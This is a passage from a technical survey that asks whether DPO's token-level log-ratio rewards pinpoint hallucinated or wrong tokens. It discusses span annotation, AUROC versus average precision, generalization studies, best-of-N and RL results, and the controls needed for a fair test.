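Much of the disagreement concerns where a span begins and ends. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), which trained small classifiers to detect hallucinations, gave partial credit for overlapping spans because annotators often disagreed on the exact boundaries. Creo and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a question asks what Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for and the answer says that "Petra van Stoveren" won silver at the 2008 Olympics in Beijing. One annotator might mark the misspelled name, another the word "silver", and a third the year and place, since she won gold in Los Angeles in 1984. A fourth might mark the entire answer because it does not address the question. If a score were lowest on "silver", whether it counted as correct would depend on who had marked the text.

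Sarti and colleagues recommend using several sets of labels for the same text. They counted how many of up to six editors had changed each word, and every detection score they plotted correlated better with that count as they added editors. With a single editor's labels, the confidence intervals of the best methods largely overlapped, so the choice of editor could change which method scored highest. Log-ratio credit is also graded, so comparing it with the number of annotators who marked a token would use more of its information than comparing it with a yes-or-no label.

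Some researchers use language models as annotators to avoid the cost of human labels. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for errors in mathematical solutions on token labels from four models and tested them against labels from GPT-5 and o3. The token F1 of their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose from below 10 to more than 61 on flawed solutions. People rated the quality of the mathematical labels at 4.63 out of 5. This is good evidence that small models can learn to locate wrong tokens from token labels, but DPO provides no such labels. The test also measured agreement with GPT-5 and o3 rather than with people who had checked the solutions.

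### From marked characters to tokens

Annotators mark spans of characters, but log-ratio credit is computed for each token, and token boundaries often fall inside words. Zhang and colleagues count a token as wrong if any of its characters is in a marked span, as do Min and colleagues. This simple rule labels many harmless tokens as errors.

In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a translation says "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "a blessing in adversity". The model writes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The mistake is choosing "dis", because "guise" is the most reasonable continuation after "a blessing in dis". But both tokens lie within the marked span, so both count as wrong.

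Suppose that the reference model gave "dis" a probability of 0.40 and "guise" 0.98, and that DPO training changed these to 0.10 and 0.97. At a beta of 1, the credits are −1.39 for "dis" and −0.01 for "guise". The score locates the error about as well as one could hope, but a token-by-token comparison would record one hit and one miss. The same translation also says "a story about" instead of "an example of". The annotator would mark all three words, although the researchers point out that the article and the preposition need not be improbable.

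The token rule therefore unfairly penalizes log-ratio credit in proportion to how many harmless tokens the spans include. One remedy is to score each span as a unit, for instance by its lowest credit. This favours long spans, which have more chances to contain a low credit. If the credits in a 120-token answer were random, a 12-token span would contain the lowest one 10 per cent of the time and a single-token span less than 1 per cent. Comparing each span with error-free passages of the same length would remove this advantage. If the credits in a span are added up instead, one large positive credit can hide a negative one, as with the line break in the earlier example.

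*CORTEX* (2026) instead adapts the score to the labels. It trains a detector for hallucinated tokens and then smooths its output, because the neighbours of a marked token usually have the same label. Smoothing would probably also improve the measured agreement between log-ratio credit and the labels, by spreading the low value of "dis" to "guise". But some of the improvement would come from imitating the way people mark text, and the smoothed credit would show less precisely which token was the mistake.

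Labels from language models can introduce a further error. When Almaghout and colleagues asked models for the positions of the spans they had marked, at least 80 per cent of the positions did not match the text of the span. They instead searched for the marked text and used its first occurrence. If the wrong word also appears earlier in the text, where it is correct, this procedure would label the earlier occurrence, and a score that flagged the real error would count as wrong.

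### The opening token of a hallucination and the tokens after it

"Dis" and "guise" are an example of a general pattern. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) tested whether the first token of a hallucinated span is easier to detect than later ones. Snel and Oh took RAGTruth answers by four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recomputed each model's output probabilities, and grouped the tokens of about 1,400 to 2,000 marked spans per model by their position in the span.

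They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong token gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. The signals they tested included perplexity, which is high when the model gives the written token a low probability, and entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Both gave an AUROC close to 0.8 for opening tokens in all four models. For later tokens, every signal was only slightly above 0.5.

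Even this small margin is doubtful. When a signal's AUROC averaged below 0.5 for a model, Snel and Oh reversed its direction, so the average could not end up below chance. The results for opening tokens also varied widely between answers. Entropy is further limited because it depends only on the preceding text. It has the same value whether the model then writes "nine" or "ten", so it can flag a place where a mistake is likely but cannot show whether the model made one.

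As with "busted knee", this happens because the later tokens fit what precedes them. Once a model has written "2008 Summer", "Olympics" is almost certain to come next, whether or not 2008 is the right year. Creo and colleagues relied on the same effect within words. The first token of a word is usually harder to predict than the rest, so they used each word's highest perplexity to keep words split into more tokens from looking less surprising on average.

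The finding about opening tokens in single models does not necessarily hold for log-ratio credit. If the reference model and the DPO-trained model give the first token of a date the same probability, its credit is zero, however low that probability is. Training may still have more room to change probabilities where several tokens are plausible. A token that is almost certain under both models must have a credit close to zero, as "guise" does.

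The theory of an ideal DPO-trained model leads to the same expectation. If judges penalize a false date once, most of the drop in expected reward has happened by the time the date has begun, and finishing the date lowers it little further. Some of the low credit should fall before the span, on words such as "born" that make a false date likely. Snel and Oh acknowledge that tokens outside the marked spans may also carry a signal. A useful test of log-ratio credit would therefore report the average credit at each position relative to the start of the span, beginning several tokens before it.

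The choice of span boundaries also complicates this. If an annotator marks "a story about", the first token is the harmless article "a", so a sharp drop in credit at "story" would appear at the span's second token. Under the stricter guideline of *DEEPO*, the span would start at "story", and the drop would appear at the first token.

A single AUROC over all marked tokens would not show the difference between the opening tokens of error spans and the rest. Suppose every span has seven tokens, within the median range of six to eight that Snel and Oh report, and the AUROC is 0.80 for opening tokens and 0.52 for the rest. The pooled AUROC is the average over all wrong tokens, (0.80 + 6 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.56, which is barely better than chance even though the score is good at finding where errors begin.

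### Rare errors and misleading AUROC values

Opening tokens are so rare that, when they are separated out, AUROC can make a weak detector look strong. Average precision shows this weakness better. To calculate it, one sorts all tokens from most to least suspicious, notes at each wrong token what share of the tokens so far are wrong, and averages these shares. A random order gives a value close to the share of wrong tokens in the text. The area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC, measures essentially the same thing.

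In an invented set of 1,000 tokens, 20 are wrong, and two scores rank the tokens differently. Score A puts 98 correct tokens, perhaps commas and line breaks, first and then all 20 wrong ones. Score B puts 10 wrong tokens first, then 196 correct ones, then the other 10 wrong ones.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens among the 20 most suspicious | 0 | 10 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average precision | 0.09 | 0.54 |
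| Average precision of a random order | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |

Score A ranks each of the 20 wrong tokens above 882 of the 980 sound ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. A reader who checks the tokens in order still has to go through 98 sound ones before reaching an error, and only 17 per cent of the tokens checked are wrong by the time all 20 errors are found. Score B also has an AUROC of 0.90, but it is far more useful for proofreading because it ranks half of the wrong tokens above every sound one, and the other half above 80 per cent of the sound ones on average.

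The two measures differ so much because errors are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 tokens were wrong and a score again ranked one tenth of the sound tokens ahead of all the wrong ones, the AUROC would still be 0.90, but the average precision would be 0.76. Because average precision depends on the error rate, it is also hard to compare between datasets. A value of 0.3 is very good for the financial answers, where about 3 per cent of tokens are wrong, but would be close to chance on a dataset where annotators had marked 30 per cent.

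Gupta and Buscaldi report both measures for a real detector, separately for the opening tokens of hallucinated spans and for the tokens that continue them. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of a model as it processes an answer, so their detectors learned from labelled spans, which log-ratio credit does not. Their main results come from answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The answers belong to a version of the PsiloQA dataset, whose labels may not come from people. These are the figures for their simplest classifier, which judges each token separately:

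| Tokens | Share of all tokens | AUROC | PR-AUC | PR-AUC relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 2.4% | 0.900 | 0.330 | 14 times |
| Continuing | 26.6% | 0.716 | 0.460 | 1.7 times |

The opening tokens are much easier to detect, as measured by AUROC. Their PR-AUC is lower only because they are so rare, and relative to chance it is much better. Still, many of the tokens the classifier flags are false alarms, which is reflected in the PR-AUC of 0.330 but not in the AUROC of 0.900. At the classifier's chosen threshold, 32 per cent of the tokens it flagged as openings were correct, and it found 39 per cent of all openings.

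In the RAGTruth answers, which Mistral 7B generated, opening tokens were rarer still, at 57 out of 11,914. The best classifier trained on Mistral's own activations had a PR-AUC of 0.221, where chance is 0.005. The best classifier trained on activations from the much smaller SmolLM2, run on the same answers, reached 0.242. Gupta and Buscaldi conclude that the model that generated a text is not necessarily the best one for finding its errors. This is relevant to log-ratio credit because a DPO-trained model can score any text, including the translations and RAGTruth answers that other models generated and people have already marked. But the difference of 0.021 is weak support for the conclusion, because each classifier was trained only once, the simpler ones did better with Mistral's activations, and with 57 positive examples a handful of tokens can change the ranking.

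Average precision can be compared with human performance as well as with chance. When Sarti and colleagues compared each of six editors with the other five on the corrected translations, the average precision was 0.28, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Ranking words by how unlikely they were under the translation model gave 0.23, about halfway from chance to the average editor. An automatic method can score above 0.28 because it can rank all the words, while an editor only changes a word or leaves it. The larger version of XCOMET, a supervised error detector, scored 0.22 with yes-or-no answers and 0.33 when the researchers used its probabilities.

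If log-ratio credit were tested on these translations, an average precision close to 0.17 would mean that the credit does not locate the words editors change. An average precision near 0.28 would mean that a model trained only on preferences between whole texts agrees with an editor about as well as another editor does.

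## Evidence without error labels: rewording, training checkpoints, answer ranking and training gains

Nobody seems to have tested log-ratio credit against error spans in ordinary text, so part of the argument about it rests on experiments without error labels. Gao and colleagues support their doubts about token credits with two studies of how well DPO's rewards work on unfamiliar answers. Other researchers have tracked the credits through training, used their totals to pick the best of several answers, or trained models on them as rewards. These experiments have some bearing on localization, but a score could do well in all of them and still fail to identify the wrong word.

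### Rewording and unfamiliar data

A DPO-RM that detects a false claim should give it low credit in any wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker requirement, that an answer's total credit should still rank it correctly after rewording. They compared DPO's total with an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an added output layer that turns its internal representation of the whole answer into a single number. Both kinds of reward model started from the same language models and learned from the same UltraFeedback pairs with the same loss, so they differed only in how they computed the reward.

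The experiment covered six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each configuration. Besides the ordinary test pairs, Razin and colleagues used three versions of the test set with paraphrased or translated answers, two mathematics datasets and one code dataset. They counted how often each kind of reward model ranked the pairs more accurately, treating differences within 1 per cent as ties. The explicit models did better on the reworded answers, while DPO's totals did about as well or better on mathematics and code.

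Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how training changes each kind of reward. An explicit reward depends mainly on the model's internal representation of the answer, which can be similar for two answers that mean the same thing. A log-ratio reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. They also construct settings in which a log-ratio model provably fails on tokens it did not see in training, while an explicit model succeeds if its representations are well organized.

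In the shop notice, DPO training halved the probability of "ten", and the lost probability had to go to other tokens. Suppose most of it went to "nine", but "10" also rose from 0.05 to 0.07. At a beta of 1, the credit of "ten" is −0.69 and that of "10" is +0.34. An error finder using these credits could then rate the same false opening time as the worst word in one answer and a good word in another.

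The rewording result makes this kind of failure plausible but does not show that it happens. Paraphrasing changes the correct words as well as the false ones, so the ranking could get worse because the credit on correct words became erratic, even if the false word still had the lowest credit in its answer. An error finder also needs some sensitivity to exact tokens. Answers offering "250k" and "38k" can be nearly the same in wording and similar in meaning, and a useful score has to change sharply with that one difference.

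Razin and colleagues also prove that a model can rank correct answers above incorrect ones by log-ratio reward without learning to write correct answers reliably. Raising this reward means making an answer more probable, so poor ranking could have meant that a model only recognizes correct answers it has learned to write. That would have seriously limited error-finding. But to give every correct answer a reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, the model never needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 2 and a beta of 1, the factor is 7.4. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a model that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one may still write correct answers fewer than eight times in a billion.

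The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A model with about 1 billion parameters learned from pairs in which the chosen answer was such a route and the rejected one was not. The log-ratio version ranked 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly and the explicit version 98.0 per cent, although the log-ratio model could not write a single correct route itself. A DPO-RM can therefore penalize flaws that it cannot avoid in its own answers. These accuracies are again for complete answers. The mistake in a faulty route is exactly at the first step between two unconnected points, but a model can rank the pair correctly without giving that step low credit.

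In an earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured more fully how much accuracy falls on unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one preference dataset at a time (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena conversations or HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues that people had judged). They then tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly after training on HH-RLHF.

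| Model | Same dataset, DPO total | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, DPO total | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |

Across all the experiments, the explicit model won 52 per cent of the comparisons on familiar data and more than 90 per cent on unfamiliar data. DPO trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. But after training on Arena conversations, Gemma-2B's DPO totals were about a point better than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another collection of chat answers.

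The two studies do not fully agree on reasoning tasks. Razin and colleagues found that log-ratio models trained on UltraFeedback kept up with explicit models on mathematics and code. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the same dataset, DPO's total ranked 71.7 per cent of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly and the explicit model ranked 83.0 per cent correctly. After training on Arena conversations, the order reversed, with 73.6 per cent for DPO and 62.0 for the explicit model. Changing the training data shifted the gap between the two by more than 20 points, which suggests that neither study settles how DPO's rewards behave on reasoning in general.

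Both kinds of reward model get worse on unfamiliar data, and for finding errors this shared decline matters more than the gap between them. With Gemma-2B, the explicit model's accuracy fell by 6.7 points and the DPO total's fell by 11.1, to 59.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. In about four pairs out of ten, the token credits added up in favour of the answer that the judges had rejected. The credits will probably deteriorate somewhat too when a DPO-RM is used to check texts from another source, such as translations or summaries by other models. But the error could have received a low credit in every wrongly ranked pair and been outweighed by other tokens.

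### How the credits change during training

If the credits mark errors, which tokens get the largest credits should not depend much on when training stops. Zhao and colleagues checked this while developing Se-DPO, which weights tokens by the size of their credit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and recorded the credits in the same 200 examples at 15 points during training. Only 56 per cent of the tokens with the largest credits early in training were still among the largest at the end.

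The 56 per cent overlap is well above chance, since the plots track the top fifth of tokens and two random fifths of a text would share 20 per cent of their tokens. In a 100-token answer, about 11 of the 20 leading tokens would stay the same, against 4 by chance. The early credits therefore have much in common with the final ones, but nearly half of the tokens a reader would have checked early in training drop off the list. The 33.6 per cent figure from the same work concerns the weights that a small additional network learns to give tokens during Se-DPO training.

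Zhao and colleagues ignored the sign of the credit, so a token that moves from +0.5 to −0.5 counts as stable. A wrong word could also keep the lowest credit in its answer throughout, while tokens with high positive credit changed the list of large credits. The overlap of the lowest credits could therefore be higher or lower than 56 per cent.

They conclude from the way the ranking settles that the excessive credit other researchers saw on line breaks reflects an early state of training, not a permanent flaw. But a checkpoint's agreement with the final model has to approach 100 per cent as training ends, whatever the final model gives credit to. The line-break example also came from a comparison that used a model trained for a full pass over its data. For the grade-school problems, that meant 45,364 pairs, more than 20 times as many as in the checkpoint analysis. Longer training evidently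 does not always remove such credit.

They also calculated how much each token's credit varied over the second half of training and compared this with the reference model's entropy at that position. The rank correlation was 0.86. Snel and Oh had found that high entropy also marks the opening tokens of hallucinated spans fairly well, so credits may fluctuate most, and be least reliable, where errors tend to begin. However, the correlation between variation and entropy was weaker for tokens with large credits, and a clearly recognized error should have a large credit.

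The fluctuations of neighbouring tokens were nearly independent, with a correlation below 0.05. If an error is in a single token, this kind of instability would damage scores that add up the tokens in a step more than it would damage a ranking of individual tokens. For example, if a wrong number has a true credit of −0.3 and every token's credit fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the wrong number on its own is three standard deviations below zero. In a step of 50 tokens, the fluctuations add up to a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the same −0.3 is less than half a standard deviation.

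### Choosing among complete answers

Most of the evidence for log-ratio credit comes from ranking whole answers. Gao and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes 4, 16 or 64 solutions to a problem and a reward model picks one. The score is the percentage of picked solutions that are correct, averaged here over the three values of N and two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and Minerva-Math.

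| Base model | EndoRM (no training on pairs) | DPO-RM | Implicit PRM | Q-RM | Prefix-value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.2 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 46.8 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, the DPO-RM is 1.8 points behind the prefix-value model at picking solutions but 11.3 points behind at finding wrong steps. The selection gap is a little larger than it looks, because even a random pick gets some problems right. The fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B averages about 20 per cent on the two benchmarks without selection. If the candidate solutions were about as good, the DPO-RM would add 6 points to a random pick and the prefix-value model would add 8.

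On Qwen3-0.6B, the DPO-RM's selection score was 5.1 points higher than EndoRM's, but the DPO-RM found wrong steps slightly less often. The same happened on Llama-3.2-1B. For these two small models, training on pairs of right and wrong solutions made the reward model better at scoring whole solutions but not at locating mistakes. The unfamiliar format of the ProcessBench solutions may partly explain this difference.

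A solution's total reward can be correct even when the rewards for its parts are wrong, because the ranking depends only on the total. In the invented example below, two models score a sound solution and a flawed one, each with three steps. The error is in step 2 of the flawed solution. The models agree on the sound solution.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, both models | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
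| Flawed, model A | −0.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Flawed, model B | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

Model A picks the sound solution, although it gives the error the highest credit in the flawed one and penalizes a harmless opening step. Model B picks the flawed solution, although it gives the error the lowest credit. A would look good and B useless in best-of-N selection, but B would do better than A on ProcessBench. Real models are unlikely to be so extreme, but the example shows why a ranking score, whether high or low, can't establish whether a model's token rewards point to errors.

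Gao and colleagues also deliberately produced a milder version of this split. The best-of-N average of their prefix-value model on MATH-500, using Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 45.2 to 46.5 when they gave late tokens more weight in training, and fell to 43.1 when they gave early tokens more weight. The model got worse at finding wrong steps with more weight on late tokens and better with more weight on early tokens.

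Late tokens best predict the outcome of a mathematical solution, but in preference data from chats the useful evidence may come at the start. A refusal, a direct reply or a friendly first sentence can show which answer a judge will prefer. DPO can then fit the preferences by changing the probabilities of the opening words, as the model in the two-token example did when it learned to begin with $u$. The credit would be concentrated in the first tokens and would rank answers well even if the factual mistakes came several sentences later, so good ranking on such pairs is particularly weak evidence that the token rewards locate errors.

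### Training with the credit as a reward

The most practical argument for log-ratio credit is that models may improve when they receive it as a reward. Gao and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. One version used only an automatic check of the final answer, while others added token-level signals from a reward model. The scores are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

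| Base model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome rewards alone | With DPO-RM credit | With prefix-value credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

DPO-RM credit helped two base models and hurt the other two, by at most a point each. Llama-3.2-3B ended up slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. Each number comes from a single training run, so the pattern is compatible with no effect.

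The training gains also do not follow the models' ability to find errors. The DPO-RM located wrong steps better than EndoRM on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and worse on the other two. If training gains depended on localization, the credit should have helped on the first pair and hurt on the second. It helped on Qwen3-8B and hurt on Qwen3-0.6B, as expected, but it hurt on Llama-3.2-3B and helped on the other Llama model.

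*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* reports clearer differences. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned from 70-billion-parameter reward models through either PPO or REINFORCE, a simpler and older algorithm. Scores are the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over GSM8K and MATH. Before this training, the model scored 45.33%.

| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
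| One reward for the whole answer | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| DPO-RM credit | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

Q-RM beat DPO-RM credit by 4.56 points with PPO and by 5.73 with REINFORCE. Yet DPO-RM was better than Q-RM at telling the right answer from the wrong one on 787 pairs of GSM8K answers. This is further evidence that accurate total rewards do not guarantee good token rewards. DPO-RM credit scored 1.29 points higher than a single reward for the whole answer with PPO, but 1.03 points lower with REINFORCE. Both used the same kind of reward model, so the training algorithm must account for some of the result.

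One likely reason is that PPO passes credit back to earlier tokens. It usually adds to each token's reward a discounted share of the rewards that follow. With the settings in that comparison, the share is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for each token it moves back. If the low credit falls on "guise" in "a blessing in disguise", 72 per cent of it still reaches "dis", where the mistake was, so PPO can make up for credit that falls a little late. It can't make up for credit that falls early, because low credit on "born" never moves forward to the false date after it.

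Q-RM often located errors better on ProcessBench, which may explain some of its advantage. But it also differs from the log ratio in what it estimates. Each Q-RM score is meant to cover everything that follows from choosing a token, including later rewards, which is closer to what these algorithms need. When Gao and colleagues trained smaller models with Q-RM and REINFORCE, the averages were 13.7, 33.4, 4.2 and 9.2 in the order of the table above. Three of these are lower than the results with DPO-RM credit, even though Q-RM was at least as good as the DPO-RM at finding wrong steps on all four base models. Finding errors more accurately therefore did not reliably produce a better model, though the comparison was unequal because the runs with DPO-RM credit also used the automatic check of final answers.

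Tests outside mathematics support the same caution. On QA-Feedback, a set of questions with supporting texts, three reward models graded relevance, factuality and completeness. Q-RM had the higher average, mainly because of relevance. On factuality, the measure closest to the errors discussed here, REINFORCE scored 0.691 with DPO-RM credit and 0.681 with Q-RM credit. The difference is too small to favour DPO, but Q-RM's overall gain clearly did not come from fewer false statements.

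A reward can improve a model without pointing to any errors. Lin and colleagues trained explicit reward models that give one score per answer. When they used such a model to choose the training pairs for two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent. When they used the totals of DPO's own token rewards instead, it rose only to 11.1 per cent. Neither version used the scores of individual tokens, so the gains came entirely from better scoring of whole answers. Because DPO's token rewards also add up to a score for the whole answer, crediting the wrong tokens may slow training without cancelling its benefit.

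Gao and colleagues observed a gain even from the one-token change in prefix value, which was almost unrelated to success. When they used it in an extended form of GRPO that also updates probable tokens the model did not choose, the average on Qwen3-0.6B rose from 16.3 to 16.7. Their explanation is that the signal steers the model towards continuations the reward model prefers, without measuring how each token affects the result. For DPO-RM credit, the same extension added 0.1 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.2 on Llama-3.2-1B.

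Judges can also reward changes that have little to do with errors. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, Se-DPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.8 per cent with DPO to 50.6. Its answers also became about 20 per cent longer, though most of the gain remained after correcting for length. On MT-Bench, which marks each answer out of ten, its average fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a run with another source of preference labels, Se-DPO scored 9.6 for writing but 3.9 for mathematics, where a single wrong token can ruin an answer. Without DPO's marks for the same categories, it is unclear whether mathematics got worse. Still, the large gains on open-ended questions do not show that the weighted tokens were the mistaken ones.

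A failure to improve is just as hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues kept updating the DPO-RM during reinforcement learning, using new solutions and their right or wrong final answers, so by the end the credits no longer came from the model whose error-finding they had tested. With the prefix-value model on Llama-3.2-1B, a simple version of such updates drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance and left the trained model worse than if the reward model had stayed fixed. On Qwen3-0.6B, correcting for an imbalance between right and wrong solutions raised the average from 15.4 to 16.7, and a different choice of reference model raised it from 15.2 to 16.7. Both effects are larger than any difference made by DPO-RM credit.

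Even perfectly placed credit can fail to help a weak model. Suppose that at the decisive point a model gives one wrong number a probability of 0.90, the right number 0.001 and other wrong numbers the remaining 0.099. Penalising that wrong number enough to halve its probability frees 0.45. If the other numbers share this in proportion to their probabilities, the right number rises to 0.0055, and the model is still wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 10.7 per cent of the MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning, so it was probably often in this position.

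## What a fair comparison requires

Low credit on wrong words does not prove that preference training taught a model to recognize errors, because words can have low credit for reasons unrelated to correctness. The tester's choices can also change the result. The controls below apply to step labels, error spans and single wrong words.

### The reference model as a baseline

Planted errors tend to be unlikely words, so a model that has never seen a preference pair may already give them low probability. Any test therefore needs the reference model's probabilities as a baseline. Suppose somebody alters the summary of a job offer, as in the Reddit example, and an annotator marks "250k" and "management position" as wrong. The table gives invented values for eight of the summary's tokens at a beta of 1.

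| Token | Label | Log-ratio credit | Log probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | sound | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| offered | sound | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 250k | wrong | −1.2 | −6.0 |
| (line break) | sound | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| great | sound | +0.2 | −2.0 |
| management | wrong | −0.4 | −5.0 |
| position | wrong | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| company | sound | −0.2 | −1.5 |

Three wrong tokens and five correct ones make 15 pairs. The wrong token has the lower credit in 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. It has the lower reference probability in 11, which gives an AUROC of 0.73. The line break has the lowest credit of all, so a reader who checked only the lowest-credit token would miss all the errors.

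The credit beats chance, but the reference model ranked the tokens better before preference training began. Without that baseline, a tester would conclude that the training had taught the model to find errors. The trained model's log probability, which at a beta of 1 is the sum of the two columns, scores 0.70 and doesn't beat the baseline either.

The log ratio divides by the reference probability, but this doesn't cancel out a token's improbability if training makes the model more confident in general. Suppose training only raised every probability to the power of 1.2 and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Apart from the rescaling, which affects all tokens at one position equally, each token's credit would be a fifth of its reference log probability. "250k" would get −1.2, as in the table, although the model had learned nothing about salaries.

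The baseline can be hard to beat. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on false translations from Sinhala into English, cites 2023 work in which the plain log probability of a translation often did as well as complex measures that need a reference translation. That result is for whole translations. The closest evidence for single tokens is from Snel and Oh, who obtained an AUROC of nearly 0.8 from entropy and perplexity on the opening tokens of hallucinations.

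Even if the credit finds errors less well than the baseline, it could still add information to it. To check this, a tester can compare each wrong token with correct tokens that the reference model found about equally unlikely. In the example, "position" (log probability −0.5) can be compared with "was" (−0.3) and the line break (−0.7). But "250k" and "management" have no match, because both are much less likely than "great" (−2), the least likely correct token. A test set therefore needs correct words that the reference model finds unlikely, such as those in a genuine offer of 250,000 dollars.

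### The zero point

Correct text can have negative credit on average, so a cutoff at zero can flag it as an error. Suppose that at one position the reference model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a beta of 1, their credits are +0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. Tokens drawn from the reference model average −0.09, as the divergence formula in *From r to Q* implies. Over a 50-token step of such positions, the expected total is −4.6 at a beta of 1 and −0.23 at a beta of 0.05. The sigmoid of −0.23 is 0.44, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the step even if it had no errors.

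If the trained model wrote the text, the average reward at the same position would be +0.09. Flagging tokens with rewards below zero would therefore flag fewer tokens in the trained model's text than in the reference model's, even if the two were equally accurate. If a test takes its flawed answers from one model and its sound answers from another, this difference could look like error detection.

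Rafailov and colleagues note that developers commonly use supervised fine-tuning to train the reference model on the preferred answers alone. The reference model then imitates those answers, so the average credit of even these good answers has to fall below zero as DPO training converges.

Ranking the tokens within an answer doesn't fully solve this, because the offset varies with how much the two models disagree at each position. Zhao and colleagues' derivation of the token reward has a similar term, which depends only on the text before the token. They argue that it doesn't affect how the tokens of one response compare. That is true of alternative tokens at the same position, but each token in a response follows a different text, so the term can differ between them.

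A tester can calculate the expected credit at each position from the two models' full next-token probabilities and subtract it from the token's credit. In the three-token example, this changes the credits to +0.43, −0.31 and −0.60. A token's adjusted credit is negative only if its original credit is below the average for tokens sampled from the reference model at that position.

### Sign and magnitude

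Testers also have to decide in advance whether low scores, high scores or large scores of either sign mark errors. *TGDPO* (2025) follows the direction the DPO loss suggests, taking a high token reward as a hint that the token is preferred in its context and a low one as a hint that it is dispreferred. *TLRS-DPO* treats high positive log ratios in rejected answers as the warning sign, and Zhao and colleagues use the absolute value.

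On the altered summary, these readings give different results from the same eight credits. Treating low credit as suspicious gives an AUROC of 0.60. Treating high credit as suspicious gives 0.40 and makes "great" the most suspicious word. Using the absolute value gives 0.63, and the line break still ranks as most suspicious. Reporting the better of the first two results would always give at least 0.5, so a score with no information would usually look slightly useful.

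### The reference model, beta and the checkpoint

A tester could also compare the trained model with the pretrained model. Suppose supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of a line break from 0.02 to 0.50, and DPO then lowered it to 0.40. At a beta of 1, the line break's credit is −0.22 against the fine-tuned model and +3.00 against the pretrained one. The second figure mostly reflects the layout learned in fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of what people preferred.

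A value of beta can be interpreted only with the formula that uses it. *TLRS-DPO* defines the reward as the log ratio divided by beta, although its loss multiplies the log ratio by beta. At a beta of 0.1, a token whose probability halved would have a credit of −0.069 if the log ratio is multiplied by beta, as is usual, and −6.9 if it is divided by beta.

Rescaling credits by a constant after they have been computed doesn't change the ranking of tokens, but training again with a different beta produces a different model. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with three values of beta and compared how often each model's summaries won against the preferred summaries. They did not report whether changing beta moved the credit to different words.

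The choice of checkpoint has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their method that calculated the token weights once, after about 4 per cent of training, and kept them fixed. On AlpacaEval 2, this version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 41.2 per cent of comparisons, 0.4 points more than ordinary DPO and 9.4 points less than the version with weights updated throughout. The early weights clearly worked less well for training than the updated ones, but these results don't show which checkpoint locates errors best.

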